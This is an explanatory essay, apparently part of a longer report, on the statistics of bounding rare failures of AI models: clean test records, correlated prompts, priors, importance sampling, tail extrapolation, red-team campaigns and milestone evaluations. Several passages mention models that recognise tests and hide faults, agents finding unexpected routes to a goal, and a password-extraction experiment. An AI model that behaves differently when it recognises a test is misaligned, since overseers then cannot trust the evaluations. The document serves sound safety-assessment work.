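An assessor with fewer tests can still state an upper bound on the failure rate, but it may be too high to be useful. After 520 clean prompts, the bound is one in 174. Kaur argues that if the harm is thought to occur about once in 10,000 prompts, a developer should report the one-in-174 bound and claim nothing more.

The row a decision-maker needs depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous system than to delay an acceptable one. If it is a hundred times worse, and the system is initially as likely to be dangerous as acceptable, the odds of danger have to fall a hundredfold before release is the better choice. That takes 915 clean tests for a harm that occurs one time in 100, and 92,097 for a harm that occurs one time in 10,000. Severe harms therefore require more evidence at every failure rate, and they are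 often also rare.

Kaur's paper is a preprint from July 2026. Kaur claims no new mathematics and credits the central bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Kaur also assumed the harm rates rather than measuring how often real models fail on these eight suites, and published estimates are sparse. The exact values do not affect the broad conclusion that such suites are adequate for failure rates of one in 100 but inadequate for one in 10,000.

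The choice of a comparison system that fails half as often matters more. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, reducing the odds tenfold takes 4,602 tests with that comparison, but only 2,302 if the comparison system never fails. Kaur also sets the largest feasible test at 100,000 independent trials. That limit looks low for cheap tests, because Gray Swan's competition drew about twice as many messages per model, although the messages were far from independent.

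### Related tests count for less

Researchers often write a modest number of prompt templates and generate many variants of each. If a model refuses to explain how to make one poison, it will probably refuse the same request about another, so the second refusal adds little evidence.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

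Here $m$ is the average number of tests in a group, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group, which is 0 if results from the same template are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are always the same. The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent tests that would give as much information as the actual tests.

If an assessor runs 2,000 prompts, made from 80 templates with 25 variants of each, and sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15% when the results are independent. If $\rho$, the correlation between results from the same template, is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, the effective sample size is 588, and the upper bound rises to about 0.5%. If $\rho$ is 1, the 2,000 prompts are equivalent to 80 independent tests, and the upper bound is almost 4%.

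Kaur warns that putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the rule of three is only an approximation, and recommends a model in which each template has its own failure rate. If those rates follow a beta distribution, the usual choice, the bound for the 2,000 prompts is 0.30%. The design effect overcorrects here, but the 0.30% bound is still twice what it would be if the tests were independent.

An assessor normally estimates $\rho$ by checking whether failures cluster in certain templates, but a clean record has no failures to check. The assessor must instead get the value from another source, such as earlier models that failed on the same prompts, or make a deliberately pessimistic assumption.

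Repeating a prompt creates a stronger form of the same problem. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. Users receive responses, and Kaur points out that nobody can calculate the failure rate per response from the published figures. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and tests. None of the documents reported how strongly the tests were related.

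Human testers can inflate the count in the same way. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has made one attempt to break the model and should not enter it in the formula as a hundred tests.

### Clean records for tasks with several steps

A single run of a long agent task can take hours, so assessors can't repeat it thousands of times. For dangerous capabilities, they sometimes divide the task into milestones and run the agent a few times from a prepared state before each one. They worry about the agent succeeding, so a clean record means that it never did.

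Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed a published record of this kind, from an evaluation of Google's Gemini 1.0 models in 2024. The task had four milestones, and the agent failed all ten runs at each. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would leave a success rate of 8.8% possible at the paper's confidence level of 97.5%. The milestones support a much lower bound, because an agent has to pass all four. In the worst case compatible with the record, it has an 8.8% chance at each, and the chance of passing four in a row is

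$$0.088^4 \approx 0.00006,$$

or about one in 16,600.

That avoids the rule of three only under the strong assumption that the agent's chance of passing each milestone is never higher than in the tests, whatever has happened before. If a single hidden factor, such as a well-chosen strategy, determines whether the agent passes every milestone, passing all four is as likely as passing one. The assessors cannot check this from forty failures. The assumption also fails if the prepared states are harder than the ones an agent reaches by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which milestone estimates were below the real success rate.

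The meaning of the record also depends on what happens to the agent after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts a deployed agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The forty clean results cover up to 185 attempts at single milestones if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Because these limits differ by a factor of about eighteen, a report of "no successes in forty runs" is incomplete unless it describes what happens after a failure.

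### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft and nuclear plants long before anyone rated language models. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of a thousand aircraft with a working life of thirty years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But a billion hours is about 114,000 years, and nobody can test for that long before the first flight.

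Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude if a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. Treating all failure rates as equally plausible beforehand, they found that the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

This gives even odds that the program will last as long again as it already has. Nearly the same formula applies when counting tests instead of time. After 2,000 clean tests, a hospital that produces a thousand notes a day has even odds of a failure within the next two days. To be 99% sure of avoiding one over those two days, it would need 198,000 clean tests. Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody is this ignorant, but the example shows how little the record contributes by itself.

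Finding and fixing failures brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fix removes a smaller part of the total. When one military system had failed 40 times in testing, its total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures it had reached. After 130 failures, the multiple had risen to 70. In data from some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Each such fault matters little, but a program can contain a great many of them. An AI system could likewise contain many rare faults after its developer has trained away every failure that testers found.

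Aviation regulators responded by not requiring a numerical error rate. The software guidelines for airliners said that available methods could not estimate error rates with enough confidence, and prescribed good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this still left a requirement that nobody could show the software met. The general safety standard IEC 61508 has a similar tension. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing for validation at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

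The best-known calculation of this sort is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a fatal crash to show that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. This is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

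Kalra and Paddock found that only a few million miles would be enough to set a useful bound on the rate of injuries, which are about seventy times as common as deaths. Here too, a feasible test would provide almost no information about the rate of deaths.

Prompts are much cheaper than road miles. If an answer and its automated scoring cost one cent, three million tests cost $30,000, which any large developer could afford. The limit for simple questions is therefore less severe than the aviation and driving examples suggest. At $10 per run, though, the same number of agent tasks would cost $30 million. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had similarly made very long simulated tests possible for conventional software. They also denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing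 can show. How much an assessor can claim depends on the system and on how much evidence someone will pay for.

They added that when tests become easy to run in large numbers, the doubt shifts to the equipment that runs them and the program that decides whether each result is correct. For AI systems, that program is often another model. If it misses a fifth of all failures regardless of type, the upper bound rises from $3/n$ to $3.75/n$, which is tolerable. If it always misses one type of failure, the assessor learns nothing about that type, however many tests they run.

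A system with ten million uses a day reaches three million in about seven hours, faster than any assessor could run that many tests. A developer could learn more about rare failures on the first day after release than in months of testing, if it can detect them, but those failures would affect customers. Releasing the system to a small group first would limit the harm while the developer builds up a record.

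### What prior knowledge can add

One objection to these numbers is that assessors always know something about a system before they test it. *Driving to Safety* treats a car as if people knew only how many miles it had driven. In a December 2025 post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list objected that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, and that the realistic question is how much the driving adds to people's existing confidence. An AI developer likewise knows how it trained a model, which safeguards surround the model, and how earlier versions behaved.

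In Bayesian statistics, the assessor expresses such knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that this knowledge is especially valuable when there are no failures to count, because priors meant to express ignorance can then give conflicting estimates. After 2,000 clean tests, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of one in 2,002. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for ignorance, gives one in 4,002. At ten million uses a day, the expected number of daily failures is about 5,000 under the first prior and 2,500 under the second.

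The paper also warns that using a cautious upper bound as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the hospital's doctors make a dosing error in 0.1% of their notes, and the model has passed 2,000 realistic tests. The model's upper bound of 0.15% is higher than the doctors' rate, so a manager who used it as an estimate would reject the model. Both average estimates are below the doctors' rate, and sensible prior knowledge could lower them further. The bound shows which error rates the tests alone can rule out, which is what someone checking a developer's claim needs to know, but a hospital choosing between two imperfect options also needs a best estimate.

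If a prior is strong enough to support a claim about rare failures, testing barely changes the estimate. One such prior puts the failure rate at about one in a million and carries the same weight as a million clean tests. After 2,000 actual clean tests, the estimate moves from one in 1,000,000 to one in 1,002,000. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example for a program that has run for a thousand hours without failure. One prior that would support an even chance of the program lasting a million hours put that chance at 46% before any testing, so the thousand hours added only four percentage points.

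A clean record is stronger evidence that a failure is impossible when the alternative is that the failure is fairly common. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a safeguard completely prevents a certain failure, and thinks that if it doesn't, the failure will occur once in 1,000 uses. After 2,000 clean tests, the probability that the safeguard is flawed falls from 10% to 1.5%. If a flawed safeguard would instead let the failure through once in 100,000 uses, the same tests lower that probability only to 9.8%.

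So whatever supports the prior has to justify the claim about the rare failure. A developer might point to its earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has produced $n$ successful products in $n$ attempts, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the probability that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. "Success" here means that a product really did have the very low failure rate, which someone would have had to establish from long use. The new product also has to resemble the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software. This makes the argument hard to apply to a new generation of AI models, trained on different data and given new abilities.

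Mathematical proof can in principle support a strong prior. But a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and the real program and surroundings may differ from that description. Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems. Drafting a discharge note is not such a problem, so a more realistic aim seems to be a proof about a narrow component, such as a program that blocks any dose above a fixed limit.

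Independent layers of protection are the most practical source of prior knowledge for a deployer. Suppose the hospital can accept one wrong dose in a million notes, and a pharmacist who checks every note catches 99% of the model's errors. The model then needs an error rate of only one in 10,000, which the assessor can show with about 30,000 clean tests instead of three million. Littlewood and Strigini recommend arranging the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on the software to be almost perfect. They also caution that when separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs failed together more often than chance would predict, because some inputs were hard for all of them. Likewise, a wrong dose that is plausible enough for the model to write may also look plausible to a tired pharmacist. If the pharmacist catches only 90% of the model's errors, the model's error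 rate has to be below one in 100,000, and the assessor needs about 300,000 clean tests.

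## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Counting only failures does not show how close a model came to failing. Suppose two models each refuse all 2,000 harmful prompts in a test, which gives both the same upper bound of 0.15% on their failure rate. If the assessor kept repeating the prompt each model was most likely to comply with, one model might comply once in fifty tries and the other once in ten million. Several methods use near misses, or change what the assessor tests, to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to measure, but each relies on an assumption in place of the missing observations.

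### Asking the same question many times

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. The simplest way to measure this is to send the query many times and count how often the behaviour occurs.

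*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, Llama answered 74% of them harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

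An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. At this scale, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of the requests. But false alarms probably do not explain most of Llama's 74%, because the same judge flagged far fewer requests for Olmo.

Counting becomes expensive as the probability falls, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample from a different model that fails more often, and then correct for the difference. To build that model, they compare the target model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on safe and unsafe examples, and add a multiple of the difference while the model writes. This gives an unsafe version of the same model. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the original model writes answer $x$, $q(x)$ is the probability that the unsafe version does, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a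 harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then $k$ answers from the unsafe version give the estimate

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and each such answer is 10,000 times less likely from the original. Of 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful, and each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. Together they count as 0.01 failures, so the original's estimated failure rate is 0.01/500, or one in 50,000. Sampling the original directly would take tens of thousands of samples to see one failure. In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of plain counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

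The method assumes that the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original in the example also gives a second kind of harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, but the unsafe version gives it only once in 100,000. An assessor with 500 samples will almost certainly miss it and report a sixth of the true probability. The formula is correct on average over all possible runs, but the estimate from a single run can be far off. The assessor also needs the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering.

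Even a precise estimate for one query is a poor guide to similar queries. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make harmful answers more likely. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst rewording. An assessor therefore also needs a way to estimate the risk from untested queries.

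### Extrapolating to untested queries

Jones and colleagues base their forecast on the observation that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries rises fairly predictably as the set grows.

1. Sample some test queries and estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. The score rises with $p$ and spreads out very small probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero.
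3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, note the share $S$ of queries that score higher. Fit a straight line, $\log S = a\psi + b$, where $a$ is negative.
4. For a deployment of $n$ queries, set $S = 1/n$ and solve for the score:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

5. Convert back with $p_n = \exp(-e^{-\psi_n})$, which is the forecast for the worst query among $n$.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of $S$ falls in a straight line.

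Along this line, $-\log p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the assessor measured the first two rows, found a factor of three quarters, and used it to forecast the rest.

| Number of queries | $-\log p$ | Worst query elicits the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 12 | once in 163,000 tries |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9 | once in 8,100 tries |
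| 10,000 | 6.75 | once in 854 tries |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | once in 158 tries |
| 1,000,000 | 3.80 | once in 45 tries |
| 10,000,000 | 2.85 | once in 17 tries |

If the assessor sent each of the 1,000 test queries once, they would almost certainly see no failures. But someone who sends ten million queries of the same kind should expect to find a query that produces the failure about once in every 17 attempts.

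The same line also gives forecasts of the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%, and of the chance of at least one failure when each deployment query gets one answer. That chance can be high even if no single query is likely to elicit the behaviour. For example, it is 86% for 100,000 queries that each have a one in 50,000 chance of doing so.

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured elicitation probabilities on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline. That baseline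 fits a bell curve to all the scores, so it depends mostly on typical queries.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Even a large factor may make little absolute difference to a very small probability, but it matters for claims about rare failures, which depend on probabilities that small.

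The main test also used a convenient substitute for harm, the probability that the model writes one particular sentence of instructions, although a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. The method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

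In place of the missing data, this method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the line stays straight beyond the last measured point. Jones and colleagues did not study queries that change after release, although attackers adapt to whatever works. They checked the method on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, but ten million uses a day is 10,000 times larger than a test of 1,000 queries.

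### How the extrapolation fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts to chatbots that a dataset had marked as toxic. The behaviour they measured was a reply that begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 test prompts for 2,050 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. The two sets were a random split of the same prompts, so a change in users' behaviour cannot explain the error.

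Their analysis separates three sources of error. The first is chance in which queries the test includes. With ten points, this tends to make the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues underestimated in only a third of their cases. The second is that the true curve may bend. The third is that the test may contain no queries of some rare kind, which makes the forecast too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum studied this last problem with an experiment in which users try to get a secret password out of a model. Unusually effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. On average, a test of 44 prompts contains 0.14 of these attacks, and a deployment of 891 prompts contains nearly three. The scores of ordinary prompts need not be informative about such attacks, so a better way of fitting the line would not help.

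One proposal is to change the model by training it until the forecast is accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But training without a constraint on risk improved the forecast partly by making the model worse, raising the highest leak probability from about 11% to over 50%. A gentler version of the constrained training, applied to the toxic prompts, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

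A good result on a forecast is weaker evidence for a third-party rating if the developer trained the model to fit that forecast, because the training may have changed the score without changing the danger. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking such models with measurements not used in training, and an assessor could keep some of these private.

Angell and colleagues also forecast risk on unseen queries and report good accuracy, but their test was easier. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test set and a "deployment" set, so rewordings of most requests probably appeared in both, and the "deployment" set was little more than twice the size of the test set. None of these three papers tested a frontier model released in 2026, so how well extrapolation works on current systems is unknown.

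### Low-probability estimation

An earlier line of work starts from the inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined low-probability estimation as the problem of estimating

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[M(x)=t],$$

the chance that an input $x$, drawn at random from a known distribution $D$, makes the model $M$ produce a particular output $t$, when that chance is too small to measure by sampling. In their experiments the model always chooses its likeliest next word, so all the randomness comes from the input.

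The experiments used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and target words with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Those true probabilities came from running the models on 4.3 billion inputs, while each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs.

One approach again used importance sampling, this time over inputs. It searches for inputs that make the model more likely to produce the target word and corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. The other approach, activation extrapolation, works without finding such inputs. Its main version records the model's activations just before the output, splits each set into two parts, and combines the first part from one run with the second part from another. This produces 4.3 billion artificial runs from 65,536 real ones, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target word. The method assumes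 that the two parts are independent, but the procedure only ensures that they are uncorrelated.

Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that trigger the failure. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero, and an assessor cannot tell whether the model is safe or the search missed those inputs.

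*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that, for the rarest words, importance sampling often returned zero and recombined activations tended to give estimates that were too high. The paper's alternative is multilevel splitting, which keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target word, makes varied copies of them, raises the threshold and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass at each of nine levels, the estimate is $0.1^9$, or one in a billion, although no single step involved a rare event. The copies have to resemble activations that real inputs would cause, and the method relies on a fitted approximation of those activations.

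The best method depended on the relative penalties for overestimates and underestimates. When the penalties were about equal, multilevel splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older recombination method could do best because it tended to overestimate. A safety assessor would usually prefer overestimates, but a method that overestimates on a four-layer model may not do so on a large one.

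Parulekar and Liu also point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody has for a real rare failure. For now, research on low-probability estimation is limited to toy problems, in which a model predicts single words from inputs whose distribution is known exactly, unlike that of a hospital's patient notes.

### Searching for a particular fault

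An assessor who suspects a specific fault can go looking for it. If a skilled search would almost certainly find the fault and comes back empty, that is strong evidence that the fault is absent. Kaur makes this precise with two probabilities. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a search campaign succeeds against a dangerous model, and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After $n$ independent campaigns that find nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by

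$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, one campaign that finds nothing lowers the odds ninefold, and two lower them 81-fold. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds ninefold that a system fails once in 1,000 prompts rather than once in 2,000. These values of $q_1$ and $q_0$ are illustrative, and Kaur did not measure them for any real red team.

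To interpret a red team's failed campaigns, readers need to know how often the team breaks acceptable models as well as how often it breaks dangerous ones. If a team breaks dangerous models 90% of the time but also breaks acceptable ones 85% of the time, five failed campaigns lower the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of less than eight. They are weaker evidence than one failed campaign by the more discriminating team.

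The whole campaign still counts as one trial because the tester adapts each message to the last reply. Counting a hundred messages as a hundred trials would turn the ninefold change into an absurd factor of $9^{100}$. A second trial requires another tester to start again without knowing what the first one tried.

To estimate $q_1$, the assessor needs a positive control, a model known to have the fault. Developers routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost never report how often their tests find the fault in them. Without that number, the assessor can't tell whether a search found nothing because the model is safe or because the search was poor. Even ten successes in ten campaigns on such models show, at 95% confidence, only that $q_1$ is at least 0.74. If $q_1$ is 0.74 and $q_0$ is still 0.1, a campaign that finds nothing lowers the odds of a fault about 3.5-fold instead of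 ninefold.

The fault in the control also has to be about as hard to find as a real one. A fault that a developer planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and a model that recognises the test may hide a fault that the control displayed openly. Estimating $q_0$ is harder, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. An assessor who can only put an upper limit on $q_0$ can use that limit, though doing so understates the evidence.

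Searching for failures also does not measure how often they occur in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues note that optimised attacks can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss behaviour when they search in the wrong place. If a red team cannot make the hospital's model write a wrong dose, the hospital has learned something about the faults the team thought of, but it still has no estimate of how many ordinary notes will contain a wrong dose.

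### Dividing a task into milestones

In the milestone record that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed, each of four milestones had ten failed runs. If we again assume an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone, the risk of completing the task stays below 1% for far more attempts when failures erase the agent's progress than when the agent keeps it. An agent that keeps its progress has more ways to complete the task, because failures can fall between its four successes.

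If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. In $B$ attempts, such a run can end at any attempt from the fourth onward, which gives $B-3$ possible endings. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most

$$(B-3)\times 0.0881^4,$$

and this stays below 1% up to $B = 169$. (The limit of 185 mentioned earlier comes from a computer-assisted calculation that avoids the slack in this formula.)

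If the agent keeps its progress, it needs four successes anywhere among its attempts, with as many failures in between as it likes:

$$\sum_{j=4}^{B}\binom{B}{j}\,0.0881^{\,j}\,(1-0.0881)^{B-j}.$$

This is about 0.8% for ten attempts and 1.2% for eleven, so the same forty clean runs support the 1% limit for at most ten attempts. With 169 attempts, an agent that kept its progress and had an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone would complete the task more than 99.9% of the time.

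The gap grows with the scale of deployment. To keep the risk below one in 10,000 over a million attempts, the assessor needs about 1,200 clean runs if each failure erases the agent's progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps it. With a checkpoint halfway, the number of clean runs needed falls between these two and grows with the square root of the number of attempts, compared with the fourth root under a full reset. A developer who lets an agent save its work to a file may therefore invalidate an earlier safety estimate without changing the model.

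All these limits assume that the agent never does better at a milestone than it did in the tests, which is false for an agent that learns from its failures. The calculation also assumes that there is no other route to the goal, but one worry about capable agents is that they will find unexpected routes.

### Failure types that have not appeared yet

Tests often reveal some kinds of failure and not others. Suppose the hospital's 2,000 test notes contain a few missing allergies and some garbled drug names, but no wrong doses. If the assessor had decided in advance to measure the rate of wrong doses, the rule of three would apply and give an upper bound of 0.15%. The rule does not justify looking at the results first and then claiming that every type of failure that did not appear is rarer than 0.15%.

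With 100 possible types that each occur in 0.15% of notes, every type has a 5% chance of staying hidden for 2,000 tests, so about five of them will. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study how common the likeliest unseen type could be. For $M$ known types and $n$ tests, a standard bound at confidence $1-\alpha$ is

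$$\frac{\log(M/\alpha)}{n}.$$

At 95% confidence this is $3/n$ for a single type and $7.6/n$ for 100 types. After 2,000 tests the hospital could say that every unseen type occurs in less than 0.38% of notes. It would need about 5,100 tests to get back to 0.15%. The bound grows slowly with the number of types. Dividing the 100 types into 10,000, for example by listing each drug separately, raises it only to $12.2/n$.

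Colombi and colleagues improve on this by using the results. A type that appeared often can't be the most likely unseen type, so it should hardly count toward $M$. Their method therefore gives each type a weight that falls as it appears more often, with an allowance for error, and they prove that no valid method can do much better in general. Simply replacing $M$ with the number of types that did not appear would be invalid, because which types are counted would then depend on the same data.

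If the number of possible failure types is unlimited, the number of tests alone cannot give a useful bound. For any proposed rate, there could be so many types just above it that at least one would almost certainly go undetected. The test results can still help, because if there were that many types, the tests would reveal many different failures. Colombi and colleagues derive a bound that uses this fact, provided the rates of all types have a finite sum.

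The correction is unnecessary if no failure of any type appeared, because the rule of three then bounds the rate of all failures together, and that bound also applies to each type. The correction matters in the usual case, where a developer has found some problems, fixed them and wants to know what others remain. Colombi and colleagues developed the method for applications such as counting species and genetic mutations. Applying it to AI tests requires the judge to recognise a new type of failure when it appears.

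### What each method buys

| Method | What it adds | What it assumes | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over answers | Risk of one query, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples | The unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original | The original has a failure that the unsafe version rarely produces |
| Extrapolation | Forecast for a deployment up to about 1,000 times larger than the test | Same kinds of query, and a straight tail | A rare kind of query is missing from the test |
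| Estimation from activations | Probabilities down to one in a billion, on toy models | Approximate independence, or a fitted model of typical activations | Real activations have a different structure |
| Targeted search | As much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts | The control resembles the real fault | The searchers look in the wrong place, or the model behaves differently under test |
| Milestones | Risk of a whole task that the agent never completed | Test chances cap real ones, and failures cost what the assessor thinks | The agent learns, saves its work or finds another route |
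| Bound on unseen types | Covers the types that did not appear, at the price of a few more tests | Independent tests and a judge that recognises each type | The tests do not resemble use |

Only the bottom two rows give an upper bound at a stated confidence, and the milestone bound depends on an untested assumption. The others give estimates or change the odds. Extrapolation is therefore more useful for warning of a problem than for certifying that a system is safe. An assessor can check a worrying forecast by sampling the worst queries again and searching near them, but there is no easy way to check a reassuring forecast before deployment. Underestimates like those on the toxic prompts would look the same as accurate forecasts of low risk.

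Milestones do not help in the hospital's case, because a single bad sentence can cause a wrong dose. An assessor with access to the weights could estimate how often the model would write a wrong dose for each of 2,000 realistic notes, extrapolate from the ten worst, and run a targeted search on a model with a planted dosing fault to see whether the search works. Agreement between these results would be stronger evidence than another 2,000 notes with no wrong doses. But multiplying the results as if they were independent would be a mistake, because the methods can miss the same failures. If the hospital treats premature infants and none of the test notes concern one, the extrapolation has no data on them, and the people running the search may not have thought of them either.

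## Whether tested behaviour matches behaviour in use

Tested behaviour can differ from behaviour in use for four reasons. First, test inputs can differ from real ones, as when test notes leave out premature infants. Second, the tests can miss a hazard because nobody thought of it. Third, the model can behave differently when it recognises a test. Fourth, the system people use can have different tools, permissions, safeguards or software from the one the assessor tested. Running more tests of the same kind does not solve any of these problems.

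### Test inputs and real inputs

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries that real people had sent to chatbots. Kaur calculated how similar the texts were, both from their words and from a neural network's representation of their meaning. Benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 for similarity to each other but about 0.06 for similarity to the real queries. Using both benchmarks adds little to using one, because they cover a narrow and partly overlapping range of prompts.

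Kaur's measurement shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, which is to be expected, since they consist of harmful requests and most ordinary traffic is harmless. The benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this. Similar wording is also only a rough guide to similar behaviour, since a model may refuse two very different requests for the same reason.

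A clean record limits the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test. To extend it to real use, someone has to assume a limit on how much the two can differ. If no kind of input is more than $c$ times as common in use as in the tests, then

$$\text{failure rate in use} \le c \times \text{failure rate in tests}.$$

Suppose premature infants account for 2% of the hospital's notes but only 0.5% of the test notes, and the tests underrepresent no other kind of note by a larger factor. Then $c$ is 4, and the upper bound of 0.15% from 2,000 clean tests becomes 0.6%. If the tests include no premature infants, no value of $c$ is large enough. The model could then get all of those notes wrong, and the hospital could rule out only a failure rate above about 2.1%.

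A safety benchmark that relies on single exchanges, in which the model gets one message and gives one answer, cannot detect a failure that develops over a long conversation or depends on what an agent did twenty steps earlier. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% rely on single exchanges.

To convert a benchmark score into a failure rate in real use, a deployer also needs to know how common the tested requests are. If a model fails on 1% of hazardous requests, and one request in a hundred is hazardous, it will fail in one use in 10,000. If only one request in 10,000 is hazardous, it will fail in one use in a million. Yu and colleagues recommend this kind of conversion and also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment. That seems right for hazards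 that the benchmark leaves out, but wrong for a benchmark made of deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI builds some of its tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

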